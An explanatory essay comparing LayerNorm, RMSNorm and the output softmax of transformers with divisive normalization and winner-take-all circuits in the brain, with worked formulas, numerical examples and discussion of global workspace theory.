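# Layer normalization and the output softmax compared with divisive normalization and winner-take-all circuits in the brain

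## The operations being compared

Layer normalization and the softmax are standard operations in the transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models. Layer normalization rescales the network's internal activity, usually twice in every layer. The output softmax, at the end of the network, turns scores for the possible next words into probabilities. Neuroscience describes similar operations. Many neurons in the cortex respond as if their input were divided by the summed activity of their neighbours, which neuroscientists call divisive normalization. Many models of how the brain settles on one percept or action rely on winner-take-all circuits, in which units inhibit one another until only one stays active.

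The similarity is relevant to consciousness as well as engineering. In global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, contents compete for a system that can hold very few of them at once. If normalization makes a transformer's internal contents compete in that way, every language model already has one ingredient of the theory. But normalization may only change the length of a vector, in which case only the formulas are similar.

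### From a token to the next word

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks up a vector for this token, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a textbook design in which the model adds a second vector to the first to encode the token's position.

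The result is the first state of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing but that every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a direction in the stream's vector space that stands for one property or concept, such as being a country.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, so that the stream at "is" can pick up something about "capital" and "France". The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole update for layer ℓ as a sum:

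$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Layers can only add to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. That would be a targeted kind of suppression that doesn't involve normalization.

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one number, the logit, which is the model's score for that token. The softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum:

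$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If the only candidates are "Paris", "a" and "located", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. No probability is exactly zero. A separate step then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. The model appends that token to the text and runs again.

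Attention also contains a softmax, which spreads weight over earlier positions in the text. The comparison with winner-take-all circuits is about the output softmax, where the candidates are words.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm takes a vector $x$ with $d$ components, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a gain $g_i$ and a bias $b_i$ that the network learned in training:

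$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)} + b_i$$

RMSNorm skips the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

In practice both divisors also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The vector (3, 1, −1, 5) has mean 2 and standard deviation about 2.24, so with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0, LayerNorm returns roughly (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). Its root mean square is 3, so RMSNorm returns roughly (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Multiplying the original vector by ten changes neither output, ignoring the tiny constant. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe this geometrically in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Before the gain and bias are applied,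 LayerNorm removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1) and rescales the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 2 in this example. RMSNorm rescales the whole vector to the same length.

Layer normalization was meant to make training faster and steadier. When the weights of one layer change, the inputs to the next layer shift together, which slows learning. An earlier remedy, batch normalization, standardized each neuron's input using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) pointed out that batch normalization depends on the batch size and is poorly suited to recurrent networks. Those networks process a sequence step by step and would need separate statistics for each step, so if a test sequence were longer than any in training, its later steps would have no statistics. Ba and colleagues therefore computed the mean and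 standard deviation over all the neurons of a layer, on a single example. In a recurrent network, this also stopped the summed inputs from growing or shrinking at every step, which makes the training signal explode or vanish.

Batch normalization adjusts a neuron's response using that neuron's responses to other inputs. Layer normalization instead uses responses across the layer to the same input, which makes it resemble an operation in the cortex.

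Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that networks could do without LayerNorm's mean subtraction. RMSNorm cut LayerNorm's running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Later measurements support the hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, five with LayerNorm (among them GPT-2 XL and GPT-J) and two with RMSNorm (Llama 2 and Llama 3). In both groups the internal vectors had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is the component that mean subtraction removes. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows algebraically that in many networks an engineer can centre the weights of the preceding linear layers so that the mean is already zero and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. An argument about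 the divisor in one therefore applies to the other for most purposes.

Where the normalization sits makes a larger difference. Write $f$ for an attention or feed-forward part. The two common arrangements are:

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h \leftarrow h + f(\text{Norm}(h)) \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm:}\quad h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h + f(h))$$

Under pre-norm, each part of a layer works from a normalized copy of the stream, and the normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged. Under post-norm, the stream itself is normalized, so everything written so far changes scale each time. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, explains that, as a result, a researcher can take the stream at any layer of a pre-norm model, apply the final normalization and the unembedding, and get a usable guess at what the model would predict at that depth. This fails in a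 post-norm model because the intermediate stream has not yet gone through the later normalizations. The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, while *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes pre-norm as the common choice in large language models.

Nothing limits the length of a pre-norm residual stream. In the models that Gupta and colleagues measured, the length grew from layer to layer, steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and varied considerably between tokens. Normalization brought the copy that each layer reads back to a length near $\sqrt{d}$ and reduced the variation by a factor of between 10 and 100. A feature can therefore be weak in the normalized copy, because other components have lengthened the stream, but remain at full strength in the stream itself. Claiming that normalization suppresses a feature is ambiguous without specifying whether the feature is weaker in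 the copy or in the stream.

Much work on the inner mechanisms of transformers leaves out normalization. Elhage and colleagues did so because, up to a variable scaling, they could merge it into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the variable scaling is the divisor, which is the part that resembles divisive normalization in the cortex.

### Divisive normalization in visual cortex

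The cortical model was developed because simpler ones failed. Around 1990, the usual model of a neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, was close to linear. The neuron took a weighted sum of the light in its patch of the visual field and fired in proportion, or pooled the squared outputs of a few such sums. Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, identify two observations that these models could not explain. Experimenters often test such neurons with gratings, patterns of parallel stripes, and most of the neurons respond best to one orientation. As the contrast of a grating rises, the response levels off, but in a linear model it would keep rising steadily. A second grating laid over the first can also weaken the response even when the neuron does not respond to that grating alone, although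 in a linear model such a grating would not affect the response.

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells inhibit one another and so normalize their responses for contrast. The equation that grew out of this proposal, in its usual present form, is:

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j w_{ij} D_j^{\,n}}$$

$R_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$. $D_i$ is its driving input, the weighted sum from the older models with negative values set to zero. The sum in the denominator runs over the neurons in the normalization pool, which typically includes neuron $i$ itself. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much neuron $j$ adds to the divisor of neuron $i$, so a pool can be broad or fade with distance. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the maximum response. The exponent $n$ steepens the response to strong inputs; *Hierarchical neural circuit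 theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* gives a typical value of about 2 for the primary visual cortex. The semisaturation constant $\sigma$ keeps the divisor above zero and sets how strong the input must be before the response starts to level off. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* puts $\sigma$ near 0.1 on a scale where the driving input runs from 0 to 1.

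Both observations follow from the arithmetic. With $\gamma$ at 100 spikes per second, $n$ at 2, $\sigma$ at 0.1 and all the weights at 1, a neuron that is active alone fires at 50 spikes per second for an input of 0.1, at 80 for 0.2 and at 94 for 0.4, so its rate levels off. If its input returns to 0.1 and an added grating drives only a second neuron, with an input of 0.2, the first neuron's rate falls from 50 to about 17 because the second neuron's input is now in the divisor.

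Researchers have since fitted versions of this equation to the retina, the smell system of the fruit fly, auditory cortex, and neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that encode how much reward an eye movement will bring. The equation describes how outputs depend on inputs but doesn't specify the wiring. Louie and Glimcher stress that different circuits and biophysical mechanisms produce the same computation in different places, which is partly why a comparison with an artificial network makes sense.

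### Winner-take-all circuits and the global workspace

A winner-take-all circuit also works by mutual inhibition, but over time. In the simplest case two units have firing rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ and steady inputs $I_1$ and $I_2$, with $I_1$ slightly the larger. Each rate decays towards zero, rises with its own input, and falls with the other unit's rate multiplied by an inhibition strength $b$. While both units are active, the gap between them changes at the rate

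$$\frac{d(r_1 - r_2)}{dt} = (b-1)(r_1 - r_2) + (I_1 - I_2)$$

If $b$ is below 1, the gap settles at a fixed size, and two units with similar inputs both stay active. If $b$ is above 1, the gap amplifies itself until the second unit becomes inactive. The first unit's activity then keeps it inactive, however close the two inputs were. Larger circuits do the same with many units, often through a shared group of inhibitory neurons. This mechanism overlaps with divisive normalization. *A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression*, which models how perception alternates when each eye sees a different image, implements the mutual inhibition between its neurons with a time-dependent version of the normalization equation.

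Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes competition of this kind across the whole brain. In his account, the brain consists largely of specialized processors that work in parallel and without consciousness on tasks such as recognizing faces, parsing grammar or guiding the hand. Their outputs compete to enter a workspace of very limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the content that enters to all the other processors, so that a person can report it, remember it and act on it. According to the theory, this broadcast makes the content conscious. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues later developed a neuronal version, in which content enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, all-or-none spread of activity that then sustains itself while inhibition keeps rival contents out.

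Three questions follow for the transformer. The first is how closely LayerNorm and RMSNorm match the cortical equation, and how closely the output softmax matches a winner-take-all circuit. The second is whether these operations make features compete, so that one gains as another loses, or only rescale them all together. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, write that the shared divisor introduces competition between units, but two units can share a divisor without either eliminating the other. The third is whether any such competition is global in the sense the workspace theory requires, with all contents competing for one limited-capacity workspace and the winner becoming available to every other process.

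## The case that LayerNorm is divisive normalization

The strongest claim is that LayerNorm is divisive normalization with some of its terms fixed. Both operations divide each unit's input by a measure of how active a group of units is at that moment, so a unit's output depends on how its input compares with the other units' inputs. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which models how people listen selectively, uses LayerNorm instead of batch normalization because LayerNorm is closer to the normalization found in sensory systems.

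### One formula for three normalizations

Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote batch, layer and divisive normalization as one operation with different settings. If $z_j$ is the summed input to unit $j$, the operation subtracts a mean and then divides:

$$v_j = z_j - \text{mean}_{A_j}(z), \qquad \tilde z_j = \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{mean}_{B_j}(v^2)}}$$

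$A_j$ is the group of units that supplies the mean, and $B_j$ is the normalization pool. In LayerNorm, $\sigma$ is zero and both groups contain every unit in the layer, on the current example. Batch normalization also has $\sigma$ at zero, but its groups contain the same unit's inputs across a batch of training examples. In divisive normalization, the groups contain only the units within some distance of unit $j$, and $\sigma$ can be above zero. A learned gain and bias can follow any of the three.

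This unity is partly a matter of definition, because the "divisive normalization" in the formula already has LayerNorm's mean subtraction, signed inputs, exponent of 2 and equal weights within the pool. The cortical equation has no mean subtraction, sets negative inputs to zero, and lets the exponent and the weights vary. Ren and colleagues quote a version with free weights and a free exponent, but they did not train networks with it.

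Ren and colleagues used their comparison of the three methods to try to improve LayerNorm. They added the constant $\sigma$, which LayerNorm lacks, and dropped the learned gain and bias. They also tried a penalty on the average absolute size of $v$ during training, which favours a few strongly active units over many weakly active ones. They tested the changes on small recurrent networks trained to predict the next word in about 42,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the results without the penalty, measured by perplexity. This is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and the other two are plain recurrent networks with different response functions.

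| Network | No normalization | LayerNorm | LayerNorm with constant | Local divisive normalization with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 115.7 | 119.2 | 102.5 | 103.7 |
| Plain, tanh units | 149.4 | 154.3 | 133.8 | 132.1 |
| Plain, ReLU units | 147.6 | 149.1 | 118.8 | 118.8 |

LayerNorm alone did slightly worse than no normalization, and LayerNorm with the constant did 10 to 20 percent better. The LSTM row reflects two changes, because Ren and colleagues also moved the normalization within that network, but they describe no such move for the plain networks. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where accuracy was 72.1 percent with LayerNorm alone, 75.7 percent without normalization, and 80.8 percent with LayerNorm and the constant. The penalty also helped, though the constant had a much larger effect in the recurrent networks.

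The last two columns are almost equal, even though the pool covers the whole layer in one and only about 30 percent of it in the other, so the size of the pool hardly mattered in these networks. This is weak evidence about cortex, because the units of a recurrent network have no natural arrangement and a unit's neighbours were therefore an arbitrary sample of the layer.

Ren and colleagues offer several explanations for why the constant helps. The clearest is that dividing by the standard deviation alone discards the overall size of the input, but when the divisor includes a known constant, one can recover the input from the output.

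### The same vector under each operation

The table shows what each operation keeps in a small example. LayerNorm and RMSNorm have every gain set to 1 and every bias set to 0, and the cortical equation has $n = 2$, $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and equal weights.

| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | (1.60, 1.07, 0.53, 0) | (0.60, 0.27, 0.07, 0) |
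| Ten times as large | unchanged | unchanged | (0.64, 0.29, 0.07, 0) |
| A tenth as large | unchanged | unchanged | (0.08, 0.04, 0.01, 0) |
| 1 added to each | unchanged | (1.46, 1.10, 0.73, 0.37) | (0.52, 0.29, 0.13, 0.03) |

LayerNorm keeps the order of the components and their even spacing, but it changes their ratios and shifts zero. The third component changes from 1 to a negative number because it is below the mean. RMSNorm keeps the ratios 3:2:1 and leaves zero at zero, so the vector's direction does not change. The input's magnitude cannot be recovered from either output.

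Divisive normalization also keeps the order and the zero, but it squares the ratios, to 9 : 4 : 1. It keeps some information about the vector's size, since the four outputs sum to 0.93 for the original vector, 0.12 for the vector a tenth as large, and almost exactly 1 for the one ten times as large.

These columns look quite different, but a short calculation connects the last two. Square the RMSNorm outputs for (3, 2, 1, 0) and divide by the number of components, and the result is (0.64, 0.29, 0.07, 0). In general, with every gain at 1,

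$$\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i^2}{d} = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The right-hand side is the cortical equation with exponent 2, equal weights and $\sigma = 0$. RMSNorm is the square root of this expression, apart from a fixed factor and the signs of the inputs. Some cortical models also contain the unsquared quantity. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, each principal neuron sums its drives, and a squaring step converts the sum into a firing rate. When the rates obey the normalization equation with exponent 2, the sum before squaring has the form of RMSNorm with a constant in the divisor.

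### Differences that neighbouring weights can cancel

In a transformer, learned weights produce the input to LayerNorm, and other learned weights act on its output. A term that divisive normalization has and LayerNorm lacks therefore matters little if those weights can supply it.

The exponent matters little here because the feed-forward part of a layer is nonlinear and can approximate the squares of the values it receives. A larger exponent favours the strongest input, which affects whether normalization averages or selects, but the network can apply the exponent after the division.

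The constant looks like a larger difference between LayerNorm and divisive normalization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance as about 10⁻⁵. A constant of that size in RMSNorm's mean square would change the outputs for (3, 2, 1, 0) only in the sixth decimal place. Without an effective constant, RMSNorm has no contrast response. If $\sigma$ were zero, the neuron in the earlier example, when active alone, would fire at 100 spikes per second for any positive input instead of levelling off gradually. A second stimulus would still suppress the neuron's response. Adding a second input of 0.2 to a first of 0.1 would cut the rate from 100 to 20 spikes per second.

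A network could restore the constant, though, by keeping one component of the residual stream at a fixed value. Appending a 1 to the example vector gives (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). Applying RMSNorm, squaring the outputs and dividing by five then gives 0.60, 0.27, 0.07 and 0 for the first four values, the same as divisive normalization with $\sigma = 1$. The fixed component serves as $\sigma$. Because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, later layers would have to increase that component to preserve its effect.

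Networks may not need a large constant. When Ren and colleagues let a 32-layer image network learn a separate $\sigma$ for each layer, the values tended to fall with depth and came close to zero in the last convolutional layer. Their point about lost information is also weaker for a pre-norm transformer, because the residual stream keeps its magnitude.

Mean subtraction is a minor detail because engineers can usually build it into the preceding linear layers. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* reports that doing so made whole models run 2 to 12 percent faster in its tests, with identical predictions. The open-weight language model families Llama, Mistral and Qwen are built with RMSNorm, which omits mean subtraction, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

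Unlike the weights in the cortical pool, LayerNorm's learned gain acts after the division and is not part of the divisor. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the outputs of LayerNorm as lying on an ellipsoid. Without the gain they would lie on a sphere, which the gain stretches by the same amounts along the same axes for every input. The next layer's weights could do the same stretching.

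### Building the operation from inhibitory neurons

The formulas for LayerNorm and divisive normalization could match even if no plausible circuit of neurons could compute LayerNorm. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inhibitory units can learn to perform LayerNorm. The networks had two hidden layers, each with 100 to 500 excitatory units and a tenth as many inhibitory ones. As in cortex, each unit either excited or inhibited all the units it connected to.

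The team trained networks to sort Fashion-MNIST images, which are small grey pictures of clothing, into ten classes, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For each image, they added one random amount to every pixel, so that overall brightness was unrelated to the class. The largest shift was 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At each setting, they tried 30 combinations of layer width and learning rate. Ordinary LayerNorm improved accuracy, and the improvement grew with the range of brightness.

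The team then replaced LayerNorm with two inhibitory populations, one that subtracted from the excitatory units' input and one that divided it. The inhibitory connections learned only to bring the mean of the excitatory activity to 0 and its mean square to 1, while the excitatory connections learned only to classify. Together, the two populations brought both statistics close to their targets, and closer than subtraction alone could. They did this using the previous layer's activity, so they had to predict the statistics that LayerNorm computes directly. But the networks still classified less accurately than networks with LayerNorm.

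What they lacked was LayerNorm's effect on learning. A network learns by passing error signals backwards from its output. The error signal $\delta_i$ for unit $i$ measures how much a small change in that unit's output would change the final error. When the signal passes back through LayerNorm it becomes, leaving out the tiny constant,

$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{1}{\text{sd}(z)}\left(\delta_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \delta_j - \frac{\hat z_i}{n}\sum_j \delta_j \hat z_j\right)$$

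where $\hat z$ is the normalized activity of the layer's $n$ units. The equation rescales the errors, centres them by subtracting their mean, and removes the part that is correlated with the activity. Once the researchers applied it to the errors in the networks with learned inhibition, those networks matched LayerNorm at all four brightness settings.

They then applied each operation alone. With centering alone, accuracy did not differ significantly from LayerNorm's, either without brightness shifts (p = 0.46) or with the widest range of shifts (p = 0.61). Rescaling alone and decorrelation alone both did significantly worse. An inhibitory unit with fixed random connections could also do the centering, with no significant loss of accuracy. This works because a randomly weighted average of many errors approaches their ordinary mean as the number of units grows.

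The result about centering probably depends on the task. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes the mean, and Eyono and colleagues acknowledge that this makes centering unusually useful. RMSNorm gives a further reason for doubt, because large language models train well with it even though its error signals follow the same kind of equation without the centering term. The finding about activity is more relevant here, because it shows that separate subtractive and divisive inhibition can approximate what LayerNorm does to a layer's responses. The model still differs from real physiology, since some connections in the divisive pathway could take either sign. Eyono and colleagues present their proposal as a hypothesis about the algorithm rather than the physiological mechanism.

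König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, make a looser comparison. They match the parts of a transformer to the cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex that spans its six layers. A column corresponds to a token, input from the thalamus to the token's first vector, and LayerNorm to gain control by inhibitory interneurons. They describe this last match as functional rather than literal, and do not claim that a column computes LayerNorm's formula, only that both mechanisms keep activity on a stable scale. They predict that disturbing inhibitory gain control should destabilize the coupling between columns and the selection of inputs.

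This kind of functional match is plausible, but almost any mechanism that keeps activity within bounds would satisfy it. The details also fit the older post-norm design better, because König and Negrello work from the original 2017 transformer and match its residual stream to persistent activity within a column. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream itself is not normalized, so the corresponding activity in the column would not be under gain control.

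### Differences that change the computation

RMSNorm and the cortical equation treat negative inputs differently, and the neighbouring weights cannot generally remove this difference. If the 0 in the example becomes −6, giving (3, 2, 1, −6), the mean square rises from 3.5 to 12.5 and the first RMSNorm output falls from 1.60 to 0.85. The cortical equation sets the −6 to zero before it enters the pool, so its outputs stay at (0.60, 0.27, 0.07, 0). In a transformer, a strongly negative component therefore weakens the others as much as an equally large positive one would. Lian and Burkitt's version of the cortical model leaves out rectification to simplify the analysis, but firing rates can't be negative, so a pool made of firing rates has to be rectified somewhere.

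Timing is a more limited difference. LayerNorm computes its divisor from its input vector in one step. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* lists several ways in which neural tissue might divide, including inhibition that lets current leak out of the cell, synapses that weaken with use, and recurrent amplification. In a recurrent amplification circuit, neurons excite one another and inhibitory cells control how strongly. Stronger inputs activate the inhibitory cells more, so the circuit amplifies them less than weak ones. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* shows that such a circuit can settle on exactly the values of the normalization equation if the input is steady, each neuron amplifies only itself, and the gains on its input and feedback equal one. One-step and recurrent normalization can therefore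 give the same result for a steady input. Unlike LayerNorm, however, the recurrent circuit takes time to settle and produces rhythms at about 40 to 60 cycles per second, which vanish from the model without normalization.

LayerNorm differs most from cortical normalization in its pool, which contains every component of one token's vector and nothing from any other token. Pools in visual cortex can also include neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the image. In König and Negrello's scheme, where columns stand for tokens, such a pool would cross token boundaries. In a transformer, only attention combines information across tokens. The cortex also doesn't use a single pool for all its neurons. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* found that normalization in the monkey's primary visual cortex differs between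 local circuits in its spatial scale, tuning and timing, even between two of the cortex's output layers.

In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021), Burg, Cadena and colleagues estimated what the normalization pools contain. They used recordings from 166 neurons in two awake macaques that watched a rapid sequence of natural images and textures, each shown for 60 milliseconds. Their model passed each image through 32 learned filters, set negative outputs to zero, raised the rest to a power, and divided each by its own weighted sum of all the filter outputs. They fitted the filters, exponents and weights to the recordings alone. Earlier models had generally assumed that every neuron with an overlapping receptive field contributes equally to the pool, whatever orientation it prefers.

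The fitted pools weighted filters unequally. Filters oriented within 45 degrees of a given filter contributed about 1.5 times as much to its divisor as filters with more different orientations. Those with the most similar orientations contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. Filters that were similar in general, not just in orientation, contributed 1.9 times as much as dissimilar ones. The fitted exponents averaged 1.61, a little below RMSNorm's exponent of 2.

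Burg and colleagues then forced each filter to weight all the others equally, which is the closest their model comes to LayerNorm's pool. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is the same model without normalization and 100 is a more complex three-layer network. The model with free weights scored 52, and the one with equal weights 41. So a uniform pool gave most of the benefit of normalization, and tuning the pool added a smaller but statistically significant amount. The images mostly covered the receptive field itself, so these results don't show how normalization works across wider regions.

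A model that predicts only modestly better can still perform a different kind of operation. Suppose two similar features have inputs of 3 and a dissimilar one has an input of 2.7, with $n = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. If every weight is 1, the outputs are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.28, in the same order as the inputs. If the weights between dissimilar features drop to 0.4, the outputs become 0.41, 0.41 and 0.47. The feature with the weakest input now gives the strongest response, because the two similar features suppress each other more than they suppress the third. Burg and colleagues connect this stronger normalization between similar features to a theory of efficient coding, which predicts that neurons should normalize one another more strongly when their responses to natural images are more redundant.

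RMSNorm cannot do this, even with help from the weights around it. Suppose that each feature $j$ has its own direction at right angles to the rest, and that earlier layers write its strength $f_j$ multiplied by a factor $s_j$. If the next layer divides by the same factor when it reads the feature, it obtains a value proportional to

$$\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2 f_j^2}}$$

Training can therefore adjust how much each feature adds to the divisor, with $s_j^2$ acting as a pool weight. But the sum is the same for every feature $i$, whereas a cortical pool can have a separate weight $w_{ij}$ for every pair of neurons. If a language model worked the same way, "France" could suppress "Italy" more than it suppresses "plural noun". Each time RMSNorm is applied, it divides all of a token's features by the same number, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

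## The case that the output softmax is a winner-take-all readout

Like RMSNorm, the output softmax divides every entry of a vector by one shared number. But it exponentiates the entries first, so an entry with a modestly higher score than the others ends up with a much larger output. Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, described the function as "a differentiable generalisation of the 'winner-take-all' operation of picking the maximum value", and named it softmax for that reason.

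Bridle worked on speech recognition and wanted to read a network's outputs as probabilities, for instance of the words a speaker might have said, so the outputs had to be positive and add up to one. The logistic function keeps each output between zero and one but acts on each separately, so it doesn't fix their total. Exponentiating the scores makes them positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to one. Picking the maximum instead would have made training very hard, because almost any small change in the scores leaves the result the same, so there is no indication of which way to adjust them. None of this reasoning came from neuroscience. Bridle remarked of some other networks in the same paper that "this is engineering, not biology". The name "softmax" therefore describes what the function approximates and isn't evidence about neurons.

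### Exponentiating before dividing

The softmax fits the cortical normalization equation if each driving input is an exponentiated logit, $D_i = e^{z_i}$. Setting $\sigma$ to 0, $\gamma$ and all the weights to 1, and the exponent $n$ to $1/T$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{D_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j D_j^{1/T}} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which users of a language model can often set. The plain softmax has $T = 1$. A low temperature has the same effect as a high exponent in the cortical equation. The normalization pool is the whole vocabulary.

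Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model has only four candidates, "Paris", "a", "located" and "known", with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities at four temperatures are:

| Temperature | "Paris" | "a" | "located" | "known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

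The ratio of token $i$'s probability to token $j$'s is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of every token that scores below the top one also falls towards zero, and the probability of "Paris" approaches one. Two tokens tied for the top score would share the probability equally. At very high temperatures all the candidates become equally likely, as Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) note in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*. So the softmax is a winner-take-all operation only in the limit of zero temperature, and how close it comes depends on the gaps between logits relative to the temperature. Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the final normalization also acts as a temperature control by limiting the size of the logits. Unlike RMSNorm, the softmax responds to the scale of its inputs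 but is unaffected by adding the same constant to all of them.

Taking logarithms at $T = 1$ turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the example the subtracted quantity is 3.44, so the log probabilities are −0.44, −1.44, −2.44 and −3.44. This quantity resembles a single inhibitory signal that reaches every candidate with equal strength. If the logit of "a" rises from 2 to 4, the signal rises to 4.36 and the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.64 to 0.26, although its own logit hasn't changed. But a shared subtraction can't reorder the candidates or widen the gap between any two of them, so any separation the softmax produces comes from the exponential.

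The softmax also has no $\sigma$ in its denominator, so its outputs don't show when all of its candidates are poor. With $\sigma = 1$, the four outputs would sum to 0.97, and if every logit fell by ten they would sum to about 0.001, much as a cortical population responds weakly when its input is weak. The extra 1 would act as a fifth candidate with a logit of 0, meaning "none of these". Without it, lowering every logit by ten leaves the outputs unchanged.

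### Sampling as a race

The random draw that picks the next token is mathematically equivalent to a competition.

Give each token a unit that fires at random moments, at an average rate of $\lambda_i = e^{z_i}$ times per second, independently of the other units and of its own past. The token whose unit fires first wins. The chance that unit $i$ is still silent at time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. To win at time $t$ it must fire at that moment while all the others are still silent, so its total chance of winning is

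$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\lambda_j t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which is the softmax. In the example the rates are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1 per second. "Paris" wins 64 percent of the races, and the first firing comes after 32 milliseconds on average. Maddison (2016), in *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo*, calls this an exponential race and uses it to unify several sampling methods. The softmax's denominator affects only the timing. A larger total makes the first firing come sooner, but the time of that firing carries no information about which unit won.

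The same race can be run on scores instead of times. A random waiting time with rate $e^{z_i}$ is a waiting time $E_i$ with rate 1, divided by $e^{z_i}$. Its negative logarithm is therefore

$$-\log\frac{E_i}{e^{z_i}} = z_i + G_i, \qquad G_i = -\log E_i$$

The random term $G_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $g$ is $\exp(-e^{-g})$. The shortest wait has the largest negative logarithm, so the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to every logit and picks the largest sum, also samples exactly from the softmax.

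If the noise for the four tokens is −0.3, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the sums are 2.7, 3.5, 1.2 and 0.6, and "a" wins. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28, a little more than the gap between "Paris" and "a", which is why "a" can win about a quarter of the time. Sampling at temperature $T$ is the same as picking the largest $z_i + T G_i$, so $T$ sets the amount of noise, and at $T = 0$ the highest logit always wins.

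Sampling from a softmax is exactly equivalent to hard winner-take-all selection applied to noisy scores. This is probably the best argument for the comparison.

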